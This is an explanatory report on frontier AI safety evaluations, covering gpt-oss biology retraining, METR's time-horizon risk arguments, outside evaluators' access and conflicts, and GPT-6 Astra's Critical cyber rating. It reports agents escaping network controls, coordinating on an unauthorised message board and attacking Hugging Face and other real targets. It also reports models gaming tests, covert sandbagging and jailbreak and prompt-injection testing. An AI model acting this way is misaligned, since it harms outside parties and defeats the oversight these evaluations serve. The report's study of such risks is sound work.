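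### Below the threshold, and close to rival models

OpenAI compared the retrained model with o3, a more capable closed model that it had already judged to be below High. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of four biology tests and lower on the other three. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran further tests and found the two models about equal on average. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High even after this retraining, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

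Because OpenAI could do little about the model after release, it also considered how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers already had. On most tests, at least one of three other open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. OpenAI did not retrain these models, so it underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This underestimate makes gpt-oss look like a larger advance than it was, so it does not weaken the case for release.

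At first OpenAI compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek's model, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 came out during the testing, and OpenAI concluded, partly because of their scores, that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. The same reasoning could justify a series of releases, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, until open models had become much more dangerous. A fixed limit such as High is meant to prevent this, so it matters where OpenAI sets the limit and whether outsiders can check it.

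OpenAI's margin also looks small compared with what Anthropic's rule required. METR described o3 as close to the High threshold, and the retrained gpt-oss was close to o3. Anthropic required a model to be sufficiently far below the threshold, whereas OpenAI concluded only that gpt-oss had not reached it. One might expect gpt-oss to face the stricter standard, since nobody could undo its release. But OpenAI had built some caution into the test by assuming a well-funded attacker with its own training methods. The two companies' thresholds and tests differ too much to say how gpt-oss would have fared under Anthropic's policy.

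### What the outside reviewers could change

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method rather than repeat the retraining. They read an early draft of the study, received unpublished details of the training data, and questioned its authors in a one-hour session.

The reviewers made 22 recommendations and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 marked urgent. For example, OpenAI added training on faulty laboratory procedures and a new test whose material was not available online. It rejected an urgent proposal to drop ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in published procedures, because ProtocolQA measured something the other tests did not. It also declined to rerun every test with a technique that takes the best of several attempts, because it expected little gain. Finally, it declined to add a comparison with closed models that would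 have counted those models' refusals.

METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations. OpenAI counted nine of these as adopted, but the totals in METR's table add up to eight. A more important disagreement was about the threshold. ProtocolQA was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not beaten the experts, so it could decide whether a later model counted as High. METR asked for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it weighed all the evidence together, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds". It did not share them, so METR reviewed the measurement without knowing what result would have stopped the release.

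OpenAI also limited the scope of the review. It considered only changes it could make within 14 business days. METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea, or consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the result for others to build on. OpenAI reviewed METR's account before publication and had METR remove a reference to differences between the draft and the final study, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

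### The $500,000 public challenge

On August 5, 2025, the day it released the weights, OpenAI opened a public red-teaming competition with $500,000 in prizes on the data science contest site Kaggle. Infosecurity Magazine described it as a challenge for gpt-oss-20b, but another account said it covered both gpt-oss models. More than 5,900 people took part and the final ranking had over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025), a notice from the German research centre MCML.

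The competition took place after gpt-oss was released, so it could not influence the release. OpenAI could use the results to improve later models and tests, and people running gpt-oss could add their own protections, but nobody could correct the copies attackers had downloaded. A new jailbreak was also of limited use to a skilled attacker, who could train the model not to refuse.

In its red-teaming competition, OpenAI asked entrants to look for new kinds of failure, such as deception, deliberate underperformance on tests and data leaks. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, welcomed the invitation to outsiders but criticised the competition for not emphasising known harms such as child sexual abuse material, misinformation, or unhealthy attachment to chatbots. Weedon found it unclear which problems OpenAI already knew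 about and whether it had dealt with them, and called for a report on how findings led to changes. There is a case for paying outsiders to look for unknown problems, which a company's own staff are likely to miss, but this does not show whether the company has fixed the problems it already knows about.

### GPT-6 Astra and the questions it refused

By September 2026 OpenAI was treating its new model, GPT-6 Astra, as High in biology, though the model's Critical rating in cybersecurity dominated its release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of four tests for the High level, each with an indicative threshold based on the performance of human experts.

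| Test | Threshold | Score as measured | Score with refusals counted as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA, errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench, errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

OpenAI reports that Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, two of them on its measured scores. It exceeded the third, on a test of tacit knowledge (the kind people usually pick up through experience or from colleagues), only after OpenAI adjusted the score for refusals.

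The test has 60 multiple-choice questions. A score of 63.33% corresponds to 38 correct answers. Astra also refused some questions or deliberately gave incomplete answers, which OpenAI treats in the same way. Counting all of these as correct raises the score to 90.00%, or 54 questions, so there must have been 16 of them:

- As measured: 38 / 60 = 63.33%
- Refusals counted as successes: (38 + 16) / 60 = 90.00%
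- Refusals left out: 38 / (60 − 16) = 86.4%

SecureBio excludes refusals when it reports its own results for Astra. On this test, that method would also put the model above the threshold, but it assumes that Astra would have done as well on the refused questions as on the others, and the refused ones may be harder. To reach 80%, Astra needed 48 correct answers, so it would have had to answer at least 10 of the 16 refused questions correctly. Guessing at random among the four options would have gotten about four of those 16 right.

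Astra's ability on this test therefore lies between 63.33% and 90.00%, and the threshold falls inside that range. Treating the threshold as crossed is the cautious choice, for much the same reason that Anthropic gave for Opus 4. The adjustment also keeps safety training from making a model look less capable than it is. Without it, a developer could lower a model's score by training it to refuse more test questions. It would be better to give the 60 questions to a version of Astra that does not refuse. OpenAI's framework calls for such versions, and the company used one for some tests of the Critical level in biology.

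A model reaches the Critical level if it could help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process alone. OpenAI gave Astra four tests of biological prediction, mostly based on unpublished laboratory data, and it did not reach the threshold on any of them. These thresholds are preliminary, and OpenAI set them partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

### From a written test to a laboratory

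A low score on a biology test is more informative than a high one, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about a procedure probably cannot guide a novice through it, but a model that answers them well may still fail to do so. Ho and Berg therefore describe high scores as highly ambiguous. Models had outperformed human experts on most of the published biology benchmarks they examined, but there was no comparable proof that novices could do the work with the models' help.

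Some tests are easier or more artificial than the real task. In ProtocolQA, a model must find errors added to published procedures, but a real attacker could look up the correct version. OpenAI retired one older test of Critical ability partly because some unfinished versions of the model had inferred how many answers were correct from a variable name containing "single_true".

A plan can also earn much of the credit on a rubric and still fail in the laboratory, because one serious mistake can ruin an experiment. If a task has ten steps and a person has a 90% chance of completing each, independently of the others, the chance of completing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The average score of 63% in the Opus 4 trial is therefore compatible with every plan failing, and Anthropic did find critical failures in all of them.

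A written test also leaves out manual skill, equipment and materials, and the need to acquire them without attracting attention. Sceptics consider these the main obstacles to a biological attack. Experts disagree about how much manual skill matters, and some whom Anthropic surveyed thought others overstated it as a barrier. A model may also be able to supply the part of a specialist's unwritten knowledge that can be put into words.

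Laboratory trials, in which novices carry out harmless procedures with and without a model, would test practical skill directly. Anthropic has funded longer studies of this question. OpenAI considered earlier trials when it assessed Astra and says further trials could change Astra's High rating. Ho and Berg warn that such trials may exaggerate the danger, because participants are given a working laboratory that an attacker would have to build, or understate it, because the trials end after a fixed period while a determined attacker could keep trying.

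## GPT-5 and Claude: what external evaluators can conclude in days or weeks

METR judged OpenAI's gpt-oss study from documents and a one-hour session with its authors. That summer it also spent three weeks testing GPT-5 directly before OpenAI released the model on August 7, 2025. METR concluded that models like GPT-5 and slightly improved versions of them were unlikely to cause a catastrophe in the ways it had examined. Few evaluators have had as long with an unreleased model, but METR still had to take several of OpenAI's statements on trust.

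### What METR looked for in GPT-5

METR concentrates on two dangers. One is that AI speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold, or otherwise causes a very rapid rise in AI ability. The other is "rogue replication", in which a model acquires and keeps the money and computers it needs to run without people, and evades attempts to shut it down. METR thinks an AI takeover is unlikely if models can do neither, though it accepts that there may be other routes to one. Both dangers can arise before a company releases a model, so METR asked what further development might lead to as well as what GPT-5 could already do.

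The main measurement was the time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person, not how long the model runs. METR has each model attempt about 170 tasks, mostly in software, ranging from very short actions to research problems that require experiments. For most of them, it paid people to do the task and timed them. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. With time on a logarithmic scale, such a curve can be written as

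p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *p* is the model's chance of success, *h* is the time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. It reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 26 minutes. Together these figures imply a β of about 0.83, and so a success rate of about 26% on a task that takes a person eight hours.

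The estimates are rough. METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, in November 2025 and estimated its horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Much of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all models in similar ways, so a comparison between two models is more reliable than either model's estimate alone.

Results also depend on elicitation. When METR ran Codex-Max with OpenAI's own coding software instead of METR's usual scaffold, the estimated horizon fell below an hour. The comparison was imperfect because METR could not run exactly the same tasks. But an evaluator who had tried only OpenAI's software might have concluded that the model was much weaker than GPT-5.

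### From a time horizon to a judgement of risk

METR's report on Codex-Max updates its conclusion about GPT-5 and sets out the steps from a time horizon of two or three hours to a risk estimate.

1. Codex-Max's horizon fits the trend of earlier models, so nothing suggests a sudden jump.
2. METR is probably not underestimating the model by much. Counting its cheating as success raises the horizon to 3 hours 50 minutes, and removing seven faulty tasks raises it to 3 hours 28 minutes.
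3. If the trend continues, even an aggressive forecast gives OpenAI's models a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. Most other ways of projecting the trend stay below 20 hours.
4. A model with a 20-hour horizon would still be too unreliable to bring about either danger.
5. The risk over the next six months is therefore low, unless the trend breaks.

The fourth step depends most on judgement, because no experiment has shown what horizon a model would need. METR argues that a tenfold speed-up would require nearly full automation. If researchers must spend a fraction *f* of the original working time checking and correcting a model's code, they can work at most 1/*f* times as fast. METR expects checking to take more than a tenth of the original time in at least some areas, so the speed-up there would stay below tenfold. It also notes that models do worse in messy real settings than on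 its tasks. Models that solved hour-long coding problems had made disastrous errors when stocking a vending machine, and in early 2025 METR found little or no benefit from AI tools for experienced open-source programmers.

METR had been making forecasts like the one in the third step for only about eight months, and it warned that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could invalidate this one. The test was also nearing the longest horizon it could measure. METR calculated that a hypothetical model matching the best result any model had achieved on each task would have a horizon of only about 10 hours on the full set, less than the forecast for April.

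METR also relied on information from OpenAI for both GPT-5 and Codex-Max. For Codex-Max, OpenAI stated that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, that it knew of no evidence directly contradicting METR's main results, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. It also stated that it was not relying on the model for critical safety work. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them.

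The statement about training is especially important because METR looked for signs of sandbagging in the model's written reasoning. It found none, but that would mean little if training had rewarded the model for hiding such reasoning. METR's conclusion therefore depends on OpenAI's honesty and on how well OpenAI knows its own model. METR says so in its report, but a summary that mentions only "low risk" omits this condition.

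OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's text on Codex-Max. OpenAI lists the GPT-5 report among the work that outsiders published after OpenAI reviewed it.

METR had also assessed whether GPT-5 might sabotage work inside OpenAI, but dropped that question for Codex-Max. It was struggling to define which kinds of sabotage to cover, and thought a convincing answer might require working much more closely with the developer.

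### Three days, a week, or 20 business days

Developers often don't disclose how long external evaluators had access to a model. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* has the fullest list of known periods. Its author, miclchen, drafted it with Claude Opus 4.6, spot-checked it and advises readers to consult the original documents. The table takes its figures from that list, except those for GPT-6 Astra, which SecureBio disclosed and NPR reported. The last column counts weekdays, including the first and last days.

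| Model | Evaluator | Period | Weekdays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | July 10 to August 1, when it shared preliminary results | 17 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | November 4 to 14, when it shared preliminary findings | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days from November 13 | 6 |
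| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | April 2 to 9 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | SecureBio | 6 calendar days | 4 |

These periods are not quite equivalent, because some are the length of access to the model and others are the time spent working on it. Official accounts of the same evaluation can also differ. OpenAI wrote that METR's work on o3 and o4-mini took 15 days, while METR wrote that it took three weeks. The two figures agree if OpenAI was counting working days.

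Two documents suggest a minimum of 20 business days. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls this appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for "substantially novel systems". A modest update may therefore need less, so METR's two weeks on Codex-Max are easier to defend than SecureBio's four days on Astra. None of the periods in the table reaches that minimum. METR's work on GPT-5 comes closest, as METR received its first checkpoint four weeks before the release.

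A shorter period mainly rules out work that an evaluator has not prepared in advance. In a few days, an organisation can run a finished set of automated tests, but it can't design a new experiment, investigate a strange result and repeat the test on a later checkpoint. SecureBio had agreed to five business days with Astra, received four, and reduced the scope of its assessment.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and similar behaviour, received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on January 24, 2026 and another two days later. Anthropic released the model on February 5. Apollo gave no formal assessment because it expected to need significant time to develop the necessary experiments. Declining was more informative than giving a reassuring report based on tests it did not trust, but Anthropic could still release the model without a formal assessment from Apollo.

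Companies can also give testers plenty of time but little access. In 2024 Google let outside testers use a checkpoint of Gemini 1.5 Pro for "a number of weeks", but they could only send it inputs and read its outputs (black-box access). More weeks of black-box testing help testers find more failures, but do not show whether a model that refuses a task is able to do it, or what it was reasoning about when it gave a suspicious answer.

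### How the terms affect the findings

The version an evaluator receives limits which findings apply to the released model. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and the UK institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If an early checkpoint can already do something dangerous, the final model probably can too, because later training usually adds ability. Results about behaviour and safeguards are less likely to hold, since a few more days of training could make a model more or less honest. An evaluator who cannot retest has to rely on the developer's assurance that little has changed.

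Confidentiality limits which findings the public sees. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with evaluators, which treat the evaluator's own work product, the terms of the agreement, and the outputs of any unreleased model version as confidential. Outputs from a checkpoint that differs from the final model therefore appear to remain confidential after launch. OpenAI must also approve what evaluators publish, so outsiders cannot infer much from an evaluator's silence. The evaluator may have found nothing, run out of time, or lacked permission to publish.

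An evaluator that refuses payment from AI companies can still have other conflicts of interest. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* says that it accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free tokens, the units in which developers bill for model use. METR has acknowledged that this access and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies", according to NPR. An evaluator that loses access to unreleased models can still test released ones, as METR did with DeepSeek's, but can no longer influence the release decision.

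Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies hold all the bargaining power and can nearly dictate terms. He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. At the time, the EU's AI Act recommended but did not require that large developers use external evaluators. The companies that signed an agreement at the White House in September 2026 voluntarily promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator.

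Personal ties are harder to avoid. METR works from a research centre that also hosts staff from AI companies, and some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company employees. There are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Excluding everyone with such ties might leave too few people able to do the work.

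Evaluators can also have larger commercial ties to the developer. More than 70 experts from the red team of Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, attacked GPT-5 before its release. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models from inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses under a separate arrangement, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the possible conflict. Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI may make it a better evaluator, but it would also have a commercial reason to hope that the tools it promotes are safe.

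### The developers' reasons, and access from inside

OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect confidential information and check facts. It offers deeper access, such as a version of a model that does not refuse requests, only when an evaluation requires it, because such access needs strict security. It offers to pay evaluators because it wants the field to have stable funding.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information about the company's safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's answer is to show evaluators more than it shows the public and have them publish their evidence and conclusions. These are real reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research, for example, could do harm if published. But Anthropic decides what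 counts as sensitive, and it also has the most to lose from an embarrassing finding.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. METR is in the highest tier, which has similar publication rights, and can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what Anthropic removed. SecureBio is in the lowest tier, so it has much less freedom than METR to publish criticism of Anthropic. Days before the announcement, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted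 significant control over what reviewers published.

METR had already tried a broader assessment in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered a one-month window and examined the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR (2026) later wrote that the depth of its access had let it put a limit on the risk without caveats that earlier projects had needed. It now considers regular reviews of a whole company much more promising for assessing misalignment than testing one model at its public release. The dangers METR studies can arise months before any customer sees a model, because the model can already speed up or sabotage research inside the company. The released product's safeguards still need their own tests, since they may be new at launch.

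When evaluators have deep access, readers can also be left with more to take on trust. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic investigating how much AI was accelerating the company's research. They saw internal test scores and computing data and held about 15 interviews. In November 2026 they estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice the earlier rate, with plausible values from 1.3 to 3 times. METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the material was proprietary and could have helped competitors speed up their own AI research.

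METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic made redactions and whether its findings relied on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they must trust METR's reading of it, much as METR trusted OpenAI's statements about GPT-5. This makes METR's independence more important. One co-author received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and declined it. Under METR's updated policy, someone in that position would have to withdraw from the work.

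### Agreeing that risk is low without accepting the argument

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, unlike in its tests of GPT-5, METR assesses an argument that Anthropic has written. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. It makes eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less severe misalignment.

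*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict on October 20. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July 2026, mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. They found Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version suggested to them that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence implied.

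It is consistent to accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it, just as a mathematician can believe a theorem and find a gap in a published proof. Here the reason is that a catastrophe of this kind requires several things to go wrong together. In a simplified form,

risk = *C* × *M* × *F*

where *C* is the chance that the model is able to cause the catastrophe, *M* is the chance that it would try if it were able, and *F* is the chance that safeguards would then fail. Suppose that *C* is 1%. The risk cannot exceed 1%, even if the model would certainly try and the safeguards would certainly fail. A reviewer who is confident about *C* can therefore agree that the risk is low while knowing very little about *M* or *F*.

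Suppose a later model raises *C* to 50%. To keep the risk at 1%, the product of *M* and *F* must be no more than 2%, and showing this requires the evidence that METR found inadequate. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the criticism matters even though METR agreed with the result. An argument from limited ability becomes weaker with each more capable model, and replacing it would require good evidence about misalignment and safeguards.

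Strong evidence that a model is well aligned is difficult to get from tests it may recognise. METR (2026) raised this doubt in March 2026 about Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose that a well-aligned model passes an assessment 99% of the time, and that a misaligned one passes 90% of the time because it notices the test and behaves well. A pass then multiplies the odds that the model is well aligned by only 1.1 (0.99/0.90). More tests of the same kind would add little, because a model that recognises one will probably recognise the others. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that models may notice tests more often than the company believes.

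METR described its own review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, before METR had employee-level access. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made only minor changes after Anthropic's comments, none of which altered its conclusions. METR was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher level of risk.

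METR had drawn a similar distinction in May, when it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate and relied on outside evidence that appeared after the report (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR much deeper access in the following months, so the public criticism did not end their relationship.

With that access, METR could also question one of Anthropic's specific judgements. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

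## GPT-6 Astra: testing and releasing a model at the highest cyber risk level

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, two days after announcing that the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the highest level in OpenAI's safety framework. It was the first model OpenAI had rated Critical, a level that requires safeguards even during development. Two incidents in July 2026 had shown that testing a model can affect real systems outside the laboratory.

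### Two tests that affected real systems

The first incident involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models taking a hacking evaluation got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and Hugging Face's. Most of the tasks the models discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some agents searched other companies' systems for the answers. Redwood Research, which investigated the incident with METR, counted about 1,200 agents that used an unauthorised message board and about 700 that attacked Hugging Face.

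Most of the activity came from an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and Astra was not involved (OpenAI, 2026). An OpenAI team saw some of the unauthorised behaviour in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant it was. OpenAI linked the attack to its own models on July 20, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. It then let three outside investigators work on its premises for a total of six days, according to METR (2026).

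The second incident took place at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body. In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. To measure the agents' full ability, AISI had given them internet access, so they had nothing to escape from, and had turned off the developers' safety filters. It had no purpose-built system for watching the test live. The attempts failed, and AISI knew of no real harm, according to a technical paper quoted by Willison (2026).

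Anthropic found four more incidents in evaluations built by one of its partners. In each, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. Good elicitation requires removing filters and supplying realistic tools, but both make a test more dangerous when something goes wrong.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

On August 7, after a few days of internal results and advice from experts, OpenAI warned that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra. Without waiting for a firm answer, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training and evaluation. It had already stopped some of Astra's training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted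 the main one on August 28.

On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the threshold. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of two conditions:

- It can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them, at all levels of severity and without human help.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of cyberattack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

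Part of the evidence came from automated tests, some of them run by the security company Irregular. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor, on all of these:

| Test | Task | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC-bench Pro | Find flaws in the software that runs code in web browsers | 79.1% | 85.4% |
| SRE-Bench | Work out what programs do without their source code, best of four attempts | 68.7% | 99.2% |
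| Sandbox Bench | Break software like that used to contain AI agents | 1 of 22 | 10 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in current software and hardware | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete a long, multi-stage attack at least once | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known browser flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the answers in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw but succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a version of the benchmark from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time on that version, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September. The two versions count success differently, so the drop from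 100% does not measure the effect of memorised answers alone.

None of these scores is a direct answer to the question in the framework. The closest evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI's experts gave Astra a well-protected browser and the core of an operating system, with source code and standard research tools. The experts supervised the work but could not offer ideas. Astra produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that version. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control within 12 hours.

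Irregular's results were less clear-cut. Astra found serious, previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that neither Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any of its seven hardest challenges.

These failures do not cancel the successes in OpenAI's laboratory. OpenAI treats its ability scores as lower bounds. For example, it would have recorded the browser test as a failure if the test had ended after 24 hours. The main exception is memorised answers, which can make a score overstate general skill. The rating still required judgement, because two successful targets are not obviously the "many" in OpenAI's definition. OpenAI chose the more cautious reading, even though this delayed the model and brought stricter requirements.

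### The safeguards that followed from the rating

OpenAI planned for the possibility that a malicious user could get Astra to develop an attack, and that Astra could take a harmful action nobody had asked for. Because such unrequested actions could happen inside the company, OpenAI encrypted Astra's checkpoints, tightened access to them and isolated the systems that ran the model. Automated monitors covered all of Astra's tool use and could alert staff, who could stop the work. Before employees could use a version of Astra as a coding agent, it had to pass alignment evaluations, which test whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits. A period of restricted use followed.

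For the public release, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse forbidden hacking requests more reliably and to refuse a wider range of them from accounts that looked risky. Separate classifiers check requests and answers, and others detect patterns inside the model that often precede harmful output. OpenAI also adapted its internal monitoring system for customer use. The adapted system checks Astra's reasoning and actions for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions, and can pause or end a conversation.

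The monitor runs alongside Astra's work, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor reacts. Some requests from outside software lack the information needed to link them into one conversation, so the monitor cannot automatically pause them. OpenAI therefore considers the model's own behaviour the main protection and the monitor a second layer.

### How OpenAI scored attacks on the model

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to jailbreaks in several ways, and the scores do not all mean the same thing.

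Static tests use a fixed list of attacks and record how often the model refuses. Astra refused 91.5% of the cyber prompts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59.0%. OpenAI ran these tests without the classifiers that protect the finished product, so an attack that worked here might still fail against the product. The comparison also favours Astra, because the prompts came from automated attackers told to break earlier GPT models, which partly explains the older models' low scores.

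Half of the static prompts came from held-out attackers, whose attacks OpenAI had kept out of the training data. Even if all of Astra's failures on the cyber prompts were in that half, it would still have refused 83% of the held-out cyber prompts, so its training also helped against unfamiliar attackers.

Multi-turn attackers read each answer and change their approach. OpenAI scores these tests by the worst case, so if an attacker gets 20 attempts and one works, the model fails. Astra did better than earlier models, again against attackers that OpenAI had not used in training.

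OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks with automated red teaming. One part of the search used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip. The automated attackers had access to Astra's reasoning and OpenAI's internal safeguard policies, which outsiders normally don't. They found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop attacks, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four private red-teaming companies could see which layer of defence had blocked an attempt, but found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. Those criteria covered how much forbidden help a jailbreak unlocked and how much of its skill Astra kept when jailbroken.

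### Repeated attempts, and what zero failures can establish

A low failure rate can still give a persistent attacker a good chance. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of 15 succeeds is

1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 14%

The security company Gray Swan tested Astra's resistance to prompt injection with 1,810 attacks from contests held earlier in 2026, covering coding, computer use and other tools. It estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed at least once 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, those figures would correspond to about 0.6% and 2.1% per attempt, and an attacker with 100 attempts against Astra would succeed at least once about 45% of the time.

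The calculation is only a guide, because some scenarios are probably much easier to attack than others. In the extreme case, 8.5% of the scenarios would fail on the first attempt and the rest would never fail, so extra attempts would not help the attacker. Attacks designed by someone who could study Astra might also succeed more often than these older ones.

In OpenAI's own prompt injection test, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, about an 18-fold reduction. On Gray Swan's test, the reduction was only about 3.5-fold when the results are converted to single attempts. OpenAI had trained Astra with the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its own test, which may explain part of the difference.

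If no attack succeeds in *n* independent trials, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the same limit as for conversations without a failure. For 300 trials this is about 1%, since a true rate of 1% would produce no successes about 5% of the time:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9%

At 95% confidence, the tester can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more, but not one of 0.9%. Ruling out rates above 0.01% would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

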